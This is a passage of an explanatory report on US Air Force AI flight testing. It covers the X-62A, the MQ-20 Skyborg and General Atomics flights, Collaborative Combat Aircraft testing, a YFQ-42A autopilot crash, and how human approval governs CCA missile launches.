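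The best-known display of trust in the AI came on May 2, 2024, when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A's front seat for about an hour. The Air Force Test Center said neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. It described the opponent as a simulated threat, but the Associated Press reporter who watched saw a second, crewed F-16, which presumably played that part. *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024), the Associated Press story as carried by the Los Angeles Times, says the jets came within 1,000 feet of each other and Kendall felt 5 g. The team had prepared for the flight since April, and one carefully rehearsed flight adds little to the evidence from 2023.

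### A gentler way to enforce limits

A safety trip takes control away completely, which can spoil a test. In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues tried an alternative called Guardrails on the X-62A. It blends the pilot's commands with an escape maneuver:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × escape

The number λ depends on a safety margin. Guardrails repeatedly predicts how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit if it immediately began its escape maneuver, usually a level 180-degree turn. When the margin is large, λ is near zero and the pilot flies as usual. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to one and the escape maneuver takes over.

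Guardrails uses the aircraft's current speed and direction, so it avoids the wide fixed margin that a fast jet would need with TACE. A jet flying parallel to a boundary can stay much closer to it than one heading straight for it.

Over five flights, pilots tried to break limits on g, altitude and position. Guardrails passed all 14 tests. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the measured load exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded slightly late. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft in still air, so small errors like this are expected. A human flew every test, and an AI agent might push against the limits in ways a pilot would not.

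### HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School removed one of the main simplifications of the ACE flights by giving an AI agent live sensor data. In a program called HAVE HEAT, an agent from Lockheed Martin used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a crewed T-38 jet trainer, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights. Chase Kohler, the test wing's spokesman, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that humans had locked onto the targets in earlier tests, while this time the AI did it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports that previous tests relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

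The change matters because a live sensor can lose its target. Search points out that infrared sensors may drop out when an aircraft does not stand out against the sky, and an agent trained on perfect data has never encountered that. HAVE HEAT shows that an agent can fly on imperfect data, at least against one trainer aircraft in an intercept, which is a simpler task than a dogfight. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin did not say how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape.

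The school ran HAVE HOLIDAYS at the same time. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes it as a test of how well different companies' technology fits into the aircraft's new computer. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on an October announcement by the test wing, names the parts:

- HAVE BALLDROP installed an agent from outside the large defense contractors.
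- HAVE DREIDEL tested software from 3Laws Robotics for keeping an autonomous aircraft within limits that its operator sets, which is the job Guardrails did for human pilots in 2024.
- HAVE THANKS tried software that helps sensors recognize targets.
- HAVE SANTA used an IBM chip to calculate many possible flight paths at once.

Shield AI and other small companies flew agents on the X-62A in 2022, so InternetUA cannot literally be right that the BALLDROP agent was the first of its kind on the aircraft. It may have been the first on the new computer. The Air Force has published little about how well any of these technologies performed, so HAVE HOLIDAYS is mostly evidence that the school can install them quickly. The teams finished ground testing for both programs within three months.

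### The radar upgrade and the VENOM F-16s

The X-62A is getting a radar, more computing power and modern data links. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center is paying for this Mission Systems Upgrade, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*. As of August 2026, the wing expected to install the radar, RTX's PhantomStrike, and make limited flights by the end of the year, with fuller tests in early 2027. A radar measures distance directly, which a single infrared sensor cannot do. The data links should let agents work with other aircraft.

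At a three-day symposium at Edwards in August, the school hoped to choose three research scenarios for the upgraded aircraft for fiscal years 2027 and 2028. More than 80 people came, and the Air Force received over 30 proposals, InternetUA reports. There is only one X-62A, so most of the proposed research will probably have to wait or be done elsewhere.

The Air Force is converting six standard F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida under a program called VENOM, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. DARPA (2026) announced on July 16 that an AI agent had begun flying one of them. A pilot stays in the cockpit and switches between human and AI control. The conversion kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, which should make the conversion easier to repeat than the X-62A's one-off design.

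DARPA did not report how well the agent flew. It plans to use the VENOM aircraft in its next program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, to test several agents together in combat beyond visual range. Search expects the agents to work out what is happening in the battle from the F-16s' own sensors, while an opponent may be trying to deceive them.

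## How did the MQ-20 tests lead to Collaborative Combat Aircraft?

The Air Force and its contractors used the MQ-20 Avenger to practice moving autonomy software from one aircraft to another and commanding an uncrewed jet from a fighter's cockpit. The CCA program now depends on both. The ET-CTF carried out the first of these flights in 2021 for Skyborg. By 2025 General Atomics, the Avenger's maker, had taken the lead, and most public information about the later flights comes from the company. It is unclear how much of Skyborg's own software reached the CCAs.

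### One autonomy system for many aircraft

An air force that buys an aircraft and its software from one company usually has to go back to that company for every change. AFRL's *Skyborg* describes an alternative, a system that engineers could move between aircraft types and extend with new programs for new missions. The government would own the system's core, which could fly the aircraft, navigate and communicate. In 2019 the Air Force made Skyborg one of its first three Vanguard programs, a group of high-priority technology projects.

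The team first demonstrated the core on April 29, 2021, on a Kratos UTAP-22 drone at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. On June 24, the same software release flew an MQ-20 at Edwards for two and a half hours. The MQ-20 has no cockpit, so a safety pilot on the ground brought it to steady, level flight before an operator handed control to Skyborg. The software then flew basic maneuvers, followed navigation commands, reacted to geofences (virtual boundaries) and kept within the aircraft's limits. The Air Force Research Laboratory named the ET-CTF as executing agent, the unit that carried out the test for Skyborg's managers.

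The laboratory said that reusing the release proved the software's "modularity, portability, and scalability." The reuse is good evidence of portability, since two different companies had built the aircraft. It is weaker evidence of scalability, because Skyborg had performed only basic tasks and had flown one aircraft at a time.

The June flight was part of Orange Flag, a large exercise that the 412th Test Wing hosts three times a year. In *Test Flag Enterprise integrates autonomy into Orange Flag* (Del Aguila, 2021), an exercise official said the flight was the first known test of an autonomous aircraft in such an event. But Skyborg did not yet work directly with crewed aircraft; the laboratory listed that as a subject for future experiments.

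On October 26, 2021, Skyborg flew two Avengers at once, again with the ET-CTF as executing agent. The jets communicated to coordinate their flying while a ground station monitored both, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Skyborg Demonstrates Unmanned-Unmanned Autonomous Teaming at Orange Flag*. The Air Force did not describe any combat tasks.

### General Atomics takes the lead

The company owns two MQ-20s and can fly them when it likes, so it kept using them as stand-ins for CCAs that did not exist yet. Its spokesman, C. Mark Brinkley, told TWZ that engineers could take data from a real flight, change the software in simulation and fly again. Besides Skyborg, the MQ-20 had flown with the company's own AI and with software from DARPA's CODE program.

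| Date | Who ran the flight | What the MQ-20 did |
|---|---|---|
| February 19–21, 2025 | General Atomics, during the wing's Orange Flag | Switched between two autonomy programs |
| October 17 or 21, 2025 | General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and L3Harris | Took orders from an F-22 over Nevada |
| Announced February 23, 2026 | General Atomics with the Air Force | Took orders from an F-22 at Edwards |
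| February 24, 2026 | General Atomics with the Air Force | Tracked aircraft by infrared |
| Announced May 27, 2026 | General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Autonodyne and military units | Took orders from a parked F-35 |

In February 2025 the MQ-20 carried both government autonomy software and Hivemind, a program from Shield AI, one of the companies whose agents had flown the X-62A. Brinkley said the jet switched from the government's software to Hivemind mid-flight. Shield AI said its software took about three weeks to install, according to TWZ's *MQ-20 Avenger Tests ‘Hivemind’ AI In Orange Flag Exercise*.

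General Atomics said the demonstration focused on air-to-air combat, but it credited Shield AI's Hivemind software only with "safe administrative phases of flight," which presumably means routine flying. The switch is therefore better evidence that engineers could connect Hivemind to the aircraft than that Hivemind could fight. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that the Avenger scored its first simulated air-to-air kill with Hivemind that June.

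### Orders from an F-22

A fighter pilot has little time to steer a second aircraft, so the idea behind the next flights was for the pilot to set a task and the drone's software to work out how to fly it.

The three companies paid for the first attempt over Nevada themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. The article dates the attempt to October 17, 2025, while The Aviationist gives October 21. The F-22 pilot used a tablet to send commands over a data link.

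At Edwards, the F-22 carried the latest government autonomy software. Its pilot told the MQ-20 to perform tactical maneuvers, change its route, patrol an area and engage airborne threats. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026), the manufacturer's own account, quotes company president David Alexander praising the mission's "flawless execution" and the software's ability to make "independent decisions" using onboard sensors. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes the threat engagements as simulated and notes the lack of published details. The flight is good evidence that the two aircraft could exchange orders and replies, but without a count of orders sent and orders carried out correctly, it shows little about how reliably they could do so.

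The infrared flight addressed another problem, which was finding a target's range without radar. A radar gives away the position of the aircraft using it, while an infrared sensor gives off no signal but measures only direction. Aviation News' *General Atomics and U.S. Air Force Advance Stealth Combat* reports that the MQ-20's software estimated a target's range from a single aircraft. One way to do this is to fly across the line of sight and measure how the target's direction changes. If the aircraft moves 2 kilometers sideways and the direction to a stationary target shifts by 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees), the target is roughly 2 / 0.04, or 50 kilometers, away. The calculation is harder for a moving target because its own motion causes part of the shift. General Atomics reported success but did not publish the size of the errors.

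In May 2026, General Atomics announced that an F-35 pilot had directed an airborne MQ-20 through satellites in low orbit. The F-35 was on the ground (*GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, 2026), so the test covered the communications and the tablet but not whether a pilot could direct the MQ-20 while flying a fighter.

### What passed to the CCA program

The best-documented link between the MQ-20 tests and Collaborative Combat Aircraft is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for connecting autonomy software to an aircraft. If the Air Force had two types of aircraft and six software suppliers, engineers would have to build twelve custom connections, one for each pairing. With a common standard, they would adapt each type of aircraft and each supplier's software once, for a total of eight adaptations. A seventh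 supplier would then require one adaptation instead of two custom connections.

The Aviationist reports that the February 2025 flight mainly tested the interfaces between Hivemind and A-GRA. A year later, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture*, engineers were using A-GRA on both CCA types, with RTX Collins software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44A. In a flight announced on February 26, 2026, the YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a chosen point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. The aircraft then switched to Lattice, software from its manufacturer, Anduril, and repeated the tests. Anduril's Jason Levin credited early work on A-GRA for the quick integration, which still took the two companies several months.

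Hivemind also moved from a General Atomics jet to a competitor's, Anduril's YFQ-44A. Shield AI may have changed much of the code in between, but the product and the interface were the same. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that, by the company's own assessment, Hivemind completed every test point needed to demonstrate full integration.

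Skyborg's contribution is harder to trace. AFRL describes the program as "transitioning" to CCA when it ended, but doesn't identify any code that the new aircraft use. Skyborg's managers wanted the government to own the core software, whereas in CCA the government owns the interface and companies compete to supply the software. The Air Force kept Skyborg's goal of portable software, but there is no public evidence that a CCA has flown Skyborg's core.

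Brig. Gen. Doug Wickert, then the 412th Test Wing's commander, said on December 5, 2024, that Edwards was testing at least 12 AI agents. They came from ACE and related projects. He said the Air Force would not use them directly in future programs but was learning from them how to test and train AI, and would apply the lessons to the first CCAs. He also acknowledged gaps in the service's ability to test AI in simulation and in the air, and said the AI sometimes did "unexpected things," according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force leveraging AI flight experiments to inform future testing efforts*.

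In his statement, Wickert described what the wing intended but did not identify a procedure that testers later used on a CCA. The separation he described was less complete for companies than for individual agents. Shield AI had supplied agents for the X-62A, and its software was flying a CCA 14 months after he spoke.

Dale White directly links the two programs. He led Skyborg's acquisition side in 2021 as a brigadier general, and by July 2026 he was a full general overseeing major weapons programs and announcing CCA results. No public account describes a transfer of staff from the ET-CTF to the Air Dominance Combined Test Force. The latter grew out of F-22 testing, which suits it to testing CCAs because the F-22 is the first fighter that the Air Force plans to pair with them.

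### The CCAs in flight

General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. The makers lead early testing, the 412th Test Wing evaluates the aircraft independently, and the Experimental Operations Unit studies how to use them, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025). Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on October 31. Levin told Losey (2025), in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*, that the YFQ-44A was semi-autonomous from the start, with no operator using "a stick and throttle" behind the scenes.

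On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says a review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that General Atomics had designed the autopilot specifically for the CCA.

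The crash illustrates a limit of portable autonomy. Engineers can move route-planning software from one jet to another, but the new jet may need a new autopilot to fly the route. Years of MQ-20 flights could not have exposed a fault in the new autopilot because the MQ-20 did not have it.

The Air Force paused YFQ-42A flights until May 21. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the service's fighter programs, told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. He had made a similar argument about the YFQ-44A in April, saying that an "85 percent solution" now was better than a perfect one that never arrived.

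That comment followed an exercise at Edwards in which the Experimental Operations Unit handled every YFQ-44A sortie without engineers or test pilots at the controls. Its members used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start automatic taxi and takeoff, and give the aircraft tasks in flight. The 412th Test Wing collected the data, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*.

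The Air Force announced production contracts for both types on June 17, less than a month after the YFQ-42A resumed flying. It also chose six companies to compete on autonomy software, according to Air Force Materiel Command. The service wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and eventually about 1,000. Several basic demonstrations came only after the order:

- Over the summer CCAs flew beside crewed fighters, but the fighters did not control them, as D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, points out.
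- In early October an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to one YFQ-44A, which carried out maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. Several units took part, including the 412th Test Wing, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.
- In November Hivemind flew CCAs in formation for the first time and practiced tactics for combat beyond visual range, as reported by Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

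In December the CCAs joined a large test exercise, a stage that Skyborg had reached with the MQ-20 in 2021. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) reports in *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF* that both types are taking part in Emerald Flag in Florida with crewed fighters.

By ordering early, the Air Force is betting that engineers can fix most remaining problems in software. If a fault requires changes to the airframe, the Air Force will have to rebuild aircraft it has already bought. The Pentagon's record gives some reason for caution about speed. GAO says in its 24th annual assessment of major weapons programs that the department still struggles to meet its schedule and capability goals, and that earlier reforms left development slow. Those findings concern weapons programs generally rather than CCA in particular.

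### Who decides to fire?

The Air Force says a CCA will not use weapons autonomously, in answer to critics who fear that machines will decide whom to kill. A human operator alone decides on any weapons release and keeps command of the aircraft "at all times," according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In the same announcement, White says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

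The two statements are compatible if the human approves the attack and the aircraft performs the steps. The first CCA missile shot, which an official caption in *Test phase* (Healy, 2026) dates to July 10, 2026, followed that pattern. An Anduril executive quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) described the sequence. The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards, and its software received a track, meaning data on a target's position and movement. An operator told it to engage, and it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. Between the order and the launch, the aircraft presumably maneuvered into range and chose the moment of release, but neither Anduril nor the Air Force has listed the steps.

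How much the human decides depends on those details. Suppose 30 seconds pass between the order and the launch, while the two aircraft approach each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour. They will be ten miles closer when the missile launches. If the target has turned away or a friendly aircraft has flown into the area, the operator's decision may no longer be a good one. The operator would need to know about the change and have time to cancel the launch. The Air Force has not published the parameters a pilot can set or how long an approval lasts.

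Approvals are harder to manage when the radio link fails, because the operator cannot give a new one or withdraw an old one. The safest rule would be to cancel all approvals when this happens, but then an enemy could disarm the aircraft by jamming the link. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng has promoted Hivemind as able to complete missions without communications or a remote pilot, though he was describing the software in general and his example was a quadcopter that searches buildings. Still, this ability means the restriction on firing depends on rules and design choices that a later government could change. Wickert thought complete reliance on "robotized warfare" was probably centuries away, partly for ethical reasons.

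The missile tests so far cannot settle these questions. In July the target was digital, existing only as data. The shot tested whether the aircraft could carry and release a missile safely and whether an operator's command would reach the weapon. The Air Dominance Combined Test Force helped check the computer models the team needed for a safe launch. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A then fired an AIM-120 at another digital target. That was the first CCA launch from an internal weapons bay, which adds the problem of getting the missile cleanly out of the aircraft.

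Accounts differ on whether the missile fired in July was inert. An Air Force spokesperson said it was in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), but The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) points to colored bands that normally indicate a live warhead and rocket fuel. The motor must have been live for the missile to fly. Whether it also carried a warhead matters little here, because the test had no target.

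Other countries had already gone further by using real targets. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma fired at a target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 successfully engaged another with an AIM-120, Trevithick reports. Unlike a digital target, a real one tests the missile's guidance. But even a test with a real target would not show whether an operator can tell an enemy fighter from an airliner, because everyone on a test range knows in advance what the target is.
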